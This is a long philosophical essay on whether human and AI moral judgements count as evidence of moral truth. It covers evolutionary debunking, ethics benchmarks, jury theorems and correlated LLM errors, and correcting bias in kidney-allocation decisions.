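The natural reply is that we can steer. People have reflected on their values for thousands of years and changed many of them. Some invented numbers show how much this could help. Suppose there is an 80% chance that evolution alone determined our verdict on some question, and a 20% chance that we reached it by reflection, which gets such questions right 90% of the time. Take the verdict that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, which evolution would favour. The probability that we accept it is

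if it is true: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98

if it is false: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82

The likelihood ratio is only about 1.2, so our acceptance of the claim is very weak evidence that it is true. If we had rejected it, the likelihood ratio for the claim being false would have been 0.18/0.02, or 9, because only reflection could have led us to reject it. So a judgment that goes against our evolved inclinations would be quite strong evidence.

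Street replies that when we reflect, we can only test some of our values against others, so if evolution distorted the values we started with, it also distorted the ones we use to correct them. In the example, reflection might then be right only half the time. If so, we would accept the claim with probability 0.9 whether it is true or false, and our verdict would not be evidence. The argument therefore depends on whether moral reflection does better than chance, and we couldn't learn that from a model of our judgements.

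The realist can instead say that evolution led us towards the moral truth, because creatures that could recognise moral truths survived better. Street calls this the tracking account, and she thinks it is bad science. We can explain why parents who valued their children's lives had more surviving descendants without adding that those lives really were valuable. Valuing their children made parents protect them, much as a reflex makes us pull a hand away from a hot stove. This explanation is simpler and clearer than the tracking account, and it explains more about why we hold these values and not others. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to a tracking relation all fail. But a realist who relies on such a relation still has to show that it explains something Street's account doesn't.

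Street concludes that realism is false, not that we know nothing about right and wrong. If moral truth depends on our attitudes, it is no surprise that evolution, which shaped those attitudes, gave us many true judgements. On her argument, people's judgements are therefore still evidence, provided we give up the idea that they are evidence of something independent of us.

Naturalists have a different reply. If being good means promoting cooperation, then goodness itself influenced which moral judgments evolution favored. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that many defenders of debunking arguments accept this reply and direct their arguments only at non-naturalists. Street thinks her dilemma also threatens naturalists who are genuine realists. They do seem to have a problem, since they must use their evolved values to decide which natural property is goodness.

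Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can answer Street whether a given moral claim, such as that pain is bad, is true or false. If pain is bad, then evolution pushed us towards the truth by making us dislike it. If pain isn't bad, then we are mistaken, but a theory isn't worse for implying that we are mistaken. This may be enough to defend realism against the charge of incoherence. But it doesn't show that our dislike of pain is evidence that pain is bad, because it doesn't establish which of the two cases we are in.

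The Harvard course handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out another common reply. Evolution also shaped our sense of what counts as a good reason to believe something, so if the argument defeats realism about moral reasons, it should also defeat realism about reasons for belief. It is much harder to accept that what we ought to believe depends on our attitudes than to accept the same about moral reasons. Street could reply that a creature with false beliefs about cliffs tends to die, so evolution had some tendency to give us reliable ways of forming such beliefs, but it is harder to see why a creature with false beliefs about its duties to strangers would have died.

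Pain is the hardest case for Street, because it seems bad whatever anyone thinks. She argues that it is bad only because of how we react to it. Some patients say that after taking certain drugs they have the same sensation but no longer mind it, and it is doubtful that the sensation is still bad for them. Realists can accept this and keep most of their view. Perhaps pain is bad only when the person feeling it dislikes it, but then it is bad even if everyone, including her, believes it doesn't matter.

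### A model of a slave-owning society

Suppose someone had trained a model on moral opinion in the American South in 1850. There would have been plenty of data, since white Southerners defended slavery in sermons, newspapers and court rulings. The model would have output "it's acceptable" for "owning slaves" and passed a held-out test.

Part of the problem is whose judgments the data included. In South Carolina and Mississippi most people were slaves, and several Southern states made it a crime to teach slaves to read or write. If the data had included everyone, the model might have given a different answer. But slavery would have been no more acceptable in a state where only one person in twenty was a slave, and a model of majority opinion there would probably have given the same answer even if the data had included everyone.

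Metaethical positions differ on what the model had missed. A naturalist can say it had the wrong data. Roughly, Railton's theory holds that an act is right if it would be rational when everyone's interests count equally. Records of whippings, escapes and families sold apart contained far more information about the slaves' interests than the owners' opinions did. Since the owners lived off slavery, they would probably have approved of it whether or not it was right, so the likelihood ratio for their approval was close to 1.

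A constructivist can say that many slave owners would have changed their minds on reflection, because they relied on false beliefs about Black people and made exceptions to principles they otherwise accepted. This is plausible, but it makes the wrongness of slavery depend on the owners' other values. On this view, an owner who knew all the facts, was perfectly consistent and didn't care about his slaves would have had no reason to free them. Many philosophers find this so hard to believe that they would rather look for a flaw in Street's argument. Simple relativists are in a worse position, because they have to say that the model was right about its own society.

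Expressivists can condemn slavery as strongly as anyone. They can say that it would have been wrong even if everybody had approved of it, because we disapprove of slavery in that imagined situation too. They would add that the model accurately described attitudes we reject.

Moral judgements can still be evidence. We regard the model's output as an error only because we trust our own judgement that slavery is wrong. But this case shows that nearly everyone who gets a say can be wrong together, and that a model can reproduce their error perfectly. The labels in today's data sets may contain errors just as serious. Some people think the way we treat farm animals is one, but a model trained on majority opinion couldn't help us find out whether they are right.

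### Can there be an answer key for ethics?

AI researchers usually measure progress with benchmarks, which combine a data set with a way of scoring a model's performance on it. LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025) that no benchmark could measure how ethical a system is. One of their main targets is using data from the Moral Machine, the website about self-driving cars. A company could score its cars by how closely their decisions matched the public's, then advertise the car with the best score as the most ethical. LaCroix and Luccioni call this reasoning a fallacy because it derives an "ought" from an "is". The website's creators presented their results as descriptive, but several of them also used the data to propose a system that would make ethical decisions by voting.

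The company could reply that it treats the public's decisions as evidence, not proof. LaCroix and Luccioni's stronger argument is that a benchmark needs correct answers. Anyone who uses a data set as the answer key for ethics assumes that moral facts exist and that we can discover them, and philosophers dispute both assumptions. If emotivism, an early form of expressivism, is true, even an ideal benchmark could measure only how well a system matches people's attitudes. Moral dilemmas are an especially bad source of answers because philosophers design them to expose conflicts between theories, not to have an agreed solution.

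LaCroix and Luccioni consider the objection that a program can learn to label pictures of unicorns correctly even though unicorns don't exist. They answer that this works because the pictures exist and people agree about what counts as a unicorn. A benchmark for social conventions would be possible in the same way, but it would measure conventions, and researchers shouldn't call it a measure of ethics.

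This is convincing about dilemmas but less so about easy cases. Realists, constructivists and expressivists can all agree that it is wrong to torture a child for fun. If a system labeled that acceptable, we could tell that something had gone wrong without settling metaethics, and even an error theorist wouldn't want to use the system. So a benchmark of easy cases could detect some bad systems, though a high score wouldn't show that a system was ethical. Choosing the cases is also risky, because many white Southerners in 1850 would have thought slavery was an easy case and judged it acceptable.

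LaCroix and Luccioni add that a benchmark would fail even if realism were true, because no data set could include all the rare situations a system might face. The limitation is serious, particularly when a mistake could kill someone. But it applies equally to benchmarks for medical diagnosis, where there are correct answers, so it seems to limit what we can conclude from a good score rather than make a benchmark impossible.

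They recommend that researchers talk about values instead of ethics, because values always belong to somebody and researchers would have to say whose they mean. Saying that the model from 1850 matched the values of white Southerners would have been accurate, but calling it ethical would have been false. The new wording makes the choice of values visible, but deciding whose values a system should follow is still a moral question.

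### Learning ethics as children do

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, is more hopeful. Railton asks how people and machines could learn to detect and respond to whatever matters ethically in a situation, such as harm or unfairness. Children seem to do much of this without instruction. Infants watch how people treat one another, predict what those people will do next, and learn when their predictions are wrong. By three or four, children in a range of cultures will resist a rule from someone in authority if they think it is harmful or unfair, and they give that as their reason. So they are not simply copying adults' verdicts.

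Railton also thinks that adults' intuitive verdicts contain more information than they appear to. Over several years he asked students in his ethics lectures about variations on the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people only by causing the death of one. He also asked how they would feel about a roommate who had done this.

| How the five are saved | Students who say one should do it | Trust in a roommate who did it |
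|---|---|---|
| Pulling a switch sends the streetcar towards one person | About 80% | Mostly unchanged |
| Waving makes the five step clear, but also makes one person step onto the track | 70–90% | Mostly unchanged |
| Pushing a large man off a bridge stops the streetcar | About 25% | Mostly lower |
| Beckoning to a large man makes him step in front of the streetcar | 30–40% | Mostly lower |

Some psychologists think people reject pushing the man because the idea of killing with their own hands triggers an emotional alarm. That wouldn't explain the students' judgments about beckoning, which involves no physical force and happens at a distance. Railton suggests that the students were asking themselves what kind of person would do such a thing. In other studies, people who were willing to push the man did score higher, on average, on scales of psychopathy and lower on altruism.

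These were informal classroom polls, as Railton acknowledges. If he is right, though, the verdicts are evidence of how far we could trust someone who acted this way. That isn't quite evidence that the act is wrong, since a utilitarian can agree that people who would push the man tend to be callous and still think that pushing him is right. A model trained only on the verdicts would also have missed their connection to trust, which Railton found by asking the students about it.

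At first, only 35% of the students approved of programming a self-driving car to hit a wall and kill its passenger to save five pedestrians, but over the years this rose to 65%. Railton suggests that the students had stopped imagining the car as a person with a character and had begun to think about which general rule would be best. If so, the early and late students were answering different questions, and a model trained on all their answers would have mixed the two.

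Railton proposes that machines should learn ethics by watching people, predicting what they will do and working with them on shared tasks, instead of following programmed principles or adopting the values of whoever is nearby. The machines would need to start with some trust in others and adjust it with experience. He points out that infants have to do the same with their own senses, because any evidence that their eyes are reliable must come through their eyes. This suggests a partial answer to Street, that we can't avoid giving our moral judgements some initial trust and should then test them.

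How well this works depends on whether people suffer for their wrong judgements. A child who misjudges the height of a step falls over, and one who cheats her friends may lose them. But a man who thought slavery was acceptable in 1850 could grow rich and keep his neighbours' respect. Railton admits that as children learn more about social life, they also come to favour people they see as part of their own group. The children of slave owners presumably objected to unfair rules at four as readily as other children do, but most still grew up to accept slavery.

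## Are pooled or corrected judgements better evidence?

Moral judgements may deserve some initial trust, as Railton suggests, but in 1850 most white Southerners were wrong about slavery. Improving people's judgements before treating them as evidence would help. One way is to pool the judgements of many people and hope that their mistakes cancel out. Another is to correct each person's judgements for known sources of error, such as ignorance and bias. Machine learning makes both easier, because a model can combine millions of judgements or predict what someone would have thought with better information.

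### How a majority can beat its members

The mathematical case for pooling is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Each of *n* judges chooses the correct answer with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, so that one judge's mistake tells us nothing about whether the others are mistaken. If *n* is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

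Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every *k* greater than *n*/2, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* judges out of *n*.

| Chance that each judge is right | Chance that a majority of 11 is right | Chance that a majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

The majority of a large group of judges is therefore almost always right if each judge is right slightly more than half the time. If each is right slightly less than half the time, adding more judges makes the majority almost certain to be wrong.

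Under the same assumptions, a vote can be very strong evidence. If a judge is right 60% of the time whichever answer is correct, her verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Suppose 61 of 101 such judges think Ines's video feed is wrong and 40 think it isn't. The 40 cancel 40 of the 61, and the remaining 21 verdicts have a combined likelihood ratio of 1.5²¹, or about 5,000. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, the same vote is equally strong evidence that the feed is fine. We can't tell from the vote which kind of judges we have, because both kinds tend to split about 60 to 40. In ethics we could test them only on cases that nobody disputes, and people who do well on those may do badly on the rest.

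In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann say the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems is that an objectively correct answer exists. An error theorist rejects that assumption for ethics. A simple relativist accepts that there is a correct answer but has no use for the theorems, because on that view the majority is right by definition.

### Judges who share their mistakes

People who grew up in the same society and read the same news tend to make the same mistakes. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two judges' errors, the average of *n* votes is as noisy as the average of

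*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.2, the 101 judges are worth 101/21, or about five. A majority of five independent judges who are each right 60% of the time is right 68% of the time, not 98%. (The majority of the 101 may do somewhat better or worse than that, depending on how they share their errors.) Recruiting more judges hardly helps, since at this correlation even a million would be worth no more than five.

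Dietrich and Spiekermann also argue that the theorem's two premises, independence and competence, are in basic tension. If we consider many moral questions together, people may be right more often than not, but their errors are correlated because a shared upbringing misleads them on the same questions. If we take one question and treat their shared upbringing as fixed, the remaining errors may be independent. But on a question where that upbringing is misleading, most of them will be wrong, and the majority verdict of a larger crowd will be wrong more reliably.

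This limits how much pooling can improve data sets like Delphi's, whose labels came mostly from white, educated Americans. Pooling will correct one worker's mistake, but not an opinion that most of the workers share.

### Agreement among language models

Agreement among language models on a moral question may be weak evidence that they are right, because the models may share the same errors. Shared errors are easier to measure in forecasting, since forecasts, unlike moral verdicts, eventually turn out right or wrong. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the errors of agents running the same model had a correlation of 0.68. By the formula above, ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent.

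Using models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The models may make similar errors because all three learned from much the same text on the public internet, or because developers trained them on human feedback in similar ways.

These figures probably exaggerate how alike the models are, though. When an election result surprises everyone, all the forecasters err in the same direction, even if they reasoned separately. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect given the difficulty of the questions. But if we pool the models' answers by majority vote, it matters little why their errors coincide, because a second model adds little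 to the first either way.

Different models also give similar moral answers. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Six Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) asked six models how they make ethical decisions and gave them classic dilemmas. Their answers largely converged on minimising harm and being fair. *The Convergent Ethics of AI?* (2025) also tested six models and found that all of them prioritised care and fairness over authority, loyalty and sanctity.

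The six systems' answers are probably not independent. Neuman and colleagues assume that all the systems learned from basically the same huge body of text, and one of them, Perplexity, uses other companies' models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Llama. The systems also recognised the trolley problem and cited the literature on it. Their agreement may therefore mostly show which moral views are common in the text they learned from and in the answers that developers reward.

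The models' agreement would be somewhat more impressive if they gave different reasons for the same verdict. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, collected more than 600 responses to six dilemmas from 13 models. They used a language model to sort the explanations into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. About half of human reasoning is at stage 4, which emphasises law and social order. About 20% of human reasoning is at stages 5 and 6, compared with 86% of the models' reasoning. The models' average stage hardly varied between dilemmas, ranging from 5.28 for one about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem.

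Kasat and colleagues suspect "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught the models how mature moral reasoning sounds without the development that normally produces it. Some models gave high-minded reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage better, which supports this suspicion. The lack of variation is weaker evidence, because a philosophy professor might also appeal to rights and principles in all six dilemmas, and two arguments at the same stage can be completely different. Still, if models use this vocabulary whatever the question, we learn little from finding it in 13 of them.

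Models agree more after discussing a question, but not because they become more reliable. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues gave five models 1,000 Moral Machine-style dilemmas about self-driving cars. The models were unanimous on 36% of the dilemmas when they voted separately and on 95% after up to five rounds of debate. Their verdicts also moved further from those of Moral Machine users. The average gap rose from 0.209 to 0.315 on a scale based on how much each feature changes the choice. The researchers think debate turned moderate preferences into simple rules, such as always saving humans.

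Part of that change may be arithmetic. If five models each save the human 80% of the time, independently, a majority will do so 94% of the time without any discussion. Moving away from the website users' judgements is also not necessarily a mistake, because those judgements don't define the right answer and many people defend a rule that always puts people before pets. But the study does show that unanimity after a debate shouldn't count as five independent votes, because each model has seen the others' answers.

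### Advice that people like

Some evidence suggests that a single model can already give better moral advice than a human expert. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, they rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but there was no significant difference in nuance.

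The word "perceived" in the study's title matters because the raters had no list of correct answers. Their ratings are also a pooled moral judgement, and 900 people may share a taste for a certain kind of prose. In an earlier study, people compared a model's moral explanations with those of students. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to that study, attributes the model's advantage to style. Developers also train models partly on which answers people prefer. A model trained that way would tend to get high ratings whether or not its advice was right, so the ratings are weak evidence that it is. They do show that people would probably listen to such a model, which makes it more important to know how good its advice is.

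### Rawls's competent judges

We could start with the verdicts least likely to be mistaken, rather than count every verdict equally. John Rawls proposed this in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, he had turned away from analysing what moral concepts mean and wanted to describe a general method for making moral decisions.

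Rawls began by defining competent moral judges. They have at least normal intelligence, know what an ordinary adult knows about the world, and are willing to listen to reasons and change their minds. They are aware of their own prejudices and can imagine how things look to the other people involved. He deliberately left their moral opinions out of the definition, because otherwise he could have confirmed his theory by choosing judges who already agreed with it.

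Even competent judges sometimes judge badly, so Rawls counted only what he called considered judgements. The judge must not stand to gain or suffer from the verdict, and she must have looked into the facts and heard both sides. She must feel certain. Her judgement must be about a real conflict of interests, and other competent judges must reach the same verdict in similar cases. She must also reach it intuitively, without deducing it from a principle. The designers of Ines's feed would fail these conditions because they profit from it, and Ines might fail them too if she answered in a rage after four hours' sleep.

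The next step is to look for principles that would lead to the same verdicts if someone simply applied them to the cases. This is rather like fitting a model to labels, but Rawls added a test that isn't part of model fitting. When a principle conflicts with a considered judgement, competent judges may decide on reflection that the principle is right and give up the judgement. Rawls later used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the result of adjusting principles and judgements until they agree.

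In *Computational ethics* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues propose a version for computers, in which researchers write the principles as algorithms and measure intuitions with surveys. In their example, an algorithm follows the reasonable-sounding principle that donated kidneys should go to the patients in the best general health. A test with real patients' data then shows that the algorithm puts poor people at a disadvantage, because poverty often causes other illnesses. The researchers could change the principle, or decide that their intuition about the poor was wrong, and test again.

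One worry is that someone could make a set of prejudices perfectly consistent. Peter Singer and R. M. Hare accused Rawls of subjectivism. O'Neil, in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, replies that Rawls relies only on judgements that competent judges share, and that everybody has to appeal to moral consensus at some point. The second claim seems right, but it doesn't show that the consensus is correct. By the jury theorem, agreement among competent judges is good evidence only if they are right more often than not and reached their views fairly independently. Intelligence and sympathy make the first condition more likely, but do much less to make the judges' views independent if they all belong to one society.

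### Subtracting ignorance, confusion and bias

A transplant surgeon told Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg about a call he got at three in the morning, when a kidney donor had died in a car crash and he had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would receive the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose a way to predict what someone like him would decide if he were alert, informed and impartial.

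Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's idea comes partly from Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice. Marshall thought most Americans knew little about the death penalty and would reject it if they knew more. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg report that a 1976 study confirmed this prediction, and they want to make similar predictions about other moral judgements and other sources of error.

They would begin by asking the public and doctors which features of patients should and shouldn't influence who gets a kidney. In their early surveys, the vast majority thought race, gender, religion and wealth shouldn't matter. Almost everyone thought urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success should. People disagreed about criminal records, mental health and the number of dependants. Next, the researchers would ask each participant to choose between pairs of patients who differ in several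 ways. A model can then estimate how much weight the participant gives each feature:

log[P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = Σ *β* × (A's value − B's value)

This is the noisy-choice formula again, with a weight *β* for each feature.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the surgeon's past choices imply a weight of 0.1 for each year of life gained and 0.6 for being a patient he likes. Patient A would gain five more years than patient B, but the surgeon likes only B. The weighted difference between A and B is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the model gives a 48% chance that he will choose A. If we set the weight on liking to zero, the difference is 0.5 and the chance rises to 62%.

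Just leaving liking out of the data might not remove his favouritism. If he mostly likes patients who live near him, a model without data on whom he likes would give weight to patients' addresses instead, and the favouritism would remain. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg make the same point about postcodes, which reveal a good deal about race and wealth. Researchers therefore need data on a bias to remove it.

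Researchers would need experiments to measure how ignorance and confusion affect people's choices. For ignorance, they could give some participants much more information than others and compare their choices. For confusion, they could describe patients by three, six or nine features. If someone gives a feature great weight only when there are nine, the long list may have confused them. The proposal includes the caveat that the other features may instead really change how much this one matters.

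The final model would approximate an ideal observer, an imaginary judge who is informed, rational and impartial. Some philosophers think that an act is wrong because such an observer would disapprove of it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg claim only that the disapproval is evidence of wrongness, and they say that ideal observers could be mistaken. Their surgeon would still make the decision himself. If the model's output differed from his judgement, he would have a reason to think again or to ask a colleague.

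### How stable are people's answers?

The proposal assumes that people have fairly settled moral views for a model to learn. Sinnott-Armstrong and others tested this assumption in two studies, reported in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). Participants were asked to attend up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session they made 60 choices between kidney patients, including six that were repeated every time. In one study 19 people provided enough data to analyse, and in the other 52 did.

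On easy choices, people gave the same answer more than 99% of the time in the larger study. One hard choice was between an underweight patient who would gain 10 years and cared for an elderly relative, and an obese patient who would gain 20 years and had no dependants. The first had also waited longer, while the second would be able to work more. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time, and on average they departed from their own usual answer 14% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues put this rate at around 10 to 18% for controversial cases overall. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer.

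Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason. In this case, people took longer over their unusual answers (13.7 seconds on average) than over their usual ones (9.1). They changed their minds most when their own weights scored the two patients almost equally. Some may have been indifferent between the two, in which case changing their answer isn't a mistake, though the result would still matter to the patients.

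The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, predictions from models of the same person in different sessions matched 80% of the time, and predictions from models of different people matched 73% of the time. The true difference is probably larger than seven points, because the models of different people had the advantage of being trained on all of each person's sessions. Models trained on a single session would also differ somewhat even if the person never wavered. For simulated people who followed one fixed rule, the predictions matched only 89% of the time.

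In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. People changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. A model trained on a person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent weights were both unstable than for the most stable people.

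If these changes are random slips, we can reduce their effect by pooling a person's answers. If each answer independently has a 14% chance of differing from her usual one, the majority of three answers will differ from it only about 5% of the time. But many participants gradually relied on fewer features. If they were getting tired, their early answers are better evidence of their values, but if they were working out what they really thought, their later answers are. Keswani and colleagues conclude that even following people's choices over time can't settle this, because choices alone don't reveal why someone changed her mind.

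*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 Americans about how they would allocate kidneys. Four changed an opinion during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements, some because they wanted to know more about the patients. Ten used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't represent. For example, someone might ignore a patient's drinking below a certain amount but count it heavily above that. A more flexible model could learn such a rule, but it would need more answers from each person, and those answers might change while they were being collected.

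The kidney studies don't meet Rawls's conditions, which exclude judgements about hypothetical cases and those that the judge doesn't feel certain about. Applying these conditions would remove much of the instability, but also most of the hard cases, which are the ones where a surgeon needs help.

### Who decides what counts as a mistake?

A more basic objection is that nobody can correct moral judgements without already having a moral view. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg list favouritism towards family and friends among the biases to correct. Favouritism is a bias in a surgeon, but many people think parents ought to favour their own children. The list also includes excessive emotion, and we can't say how much anger at cruelty is excessive without deciding how bad cruelty is. Even correcting for ignorance requires choosing which facts are relevant. People who learn how long a patient has waited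 for a kidney may judge differently from people who learn why the patient's kidneys failed.

Asking the public which features should count doesn't solve the problem, because the public's answer can be biased too. Participants today reject race as a reason for giving someone a kidney. A similar survey of white Southerners in 1850 would probably have listed race as a relevant feature, and the "corrected" model would have kept it. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, argues more generally that a system that learns its values entirely from data can be right only by luck. Olson wants to give such systems a few basic moral principles and then retrain them on data with the verdicts reversed. A good system would change its verdicts about what to wear to a meeting, but not about whether it is wrong to hurt people. Olson concedes it is a serious objection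 that the principles would still come from the programmers.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that they aren't imposing outside standards. People criticise others for being ignorant, confused or biased, so these are errors by their own standards. This reply works well for some errors. As Awad and colleagues note, most people don't know how painful dialysis is or how long someone can live on it. Suppose a participant chose a patient because she thought dialysis was harmless, and changes her mind when she learns the truth. To prefer her second judgement, we need only assume that true beliefs are a better basis for a decision than false ones, which hardly anyone disputes, whatever else they believe about ethics.

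Correction also works when a judge disowns an influence after seeing it. Our invented surgeon would presumably be embarrassed to learn how much his liking for a patient affected his decisions. But if he learned that he favours parents of young children, he might decide on reflection that this was right, even if he hadn't realised he was doing it. The model can reveal the pattern but can't determine whether it is a bias, so researchers should ask him before they remove it. Informed people openly disagree about whether features such as past crimes should count, so in those cases there may be no error to correct.

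So there are uncontroversial corrections, and they can make judgements better evidence. Suppose the surgeon's liking for a patient decides 30% of his choices, and he picks the right patient in 70% of the rest. The probability that he chooses the patient he likes is then

if that patient is the right choice: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79

if the other patient is: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51

The likelihood ratio is about 1.5. Without the favouritism, it would be 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. But removing a bias helps only if the judgement is better than chance without it, and Street's evolutionary argument gives reason to doubt that it is.

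Correction is most useful for errors that many people share, since pooling already reduces the effect of the others. If better information reduced the correlation between our 101 judges' errors from 0.2 to 0.05, they would provide about as much evidence as 17 independent judges instead of five. If each judge was still right 60% of the time, a majority of 17 independent judges would be right 80% of the time, compared with 68% for five. This benefit could disappear if everyone used the same model to correct their judgements. A hundred surgeons who all deferred to one program would share its mistakes, so their agreement would provide about as much evidence as a single opinion.
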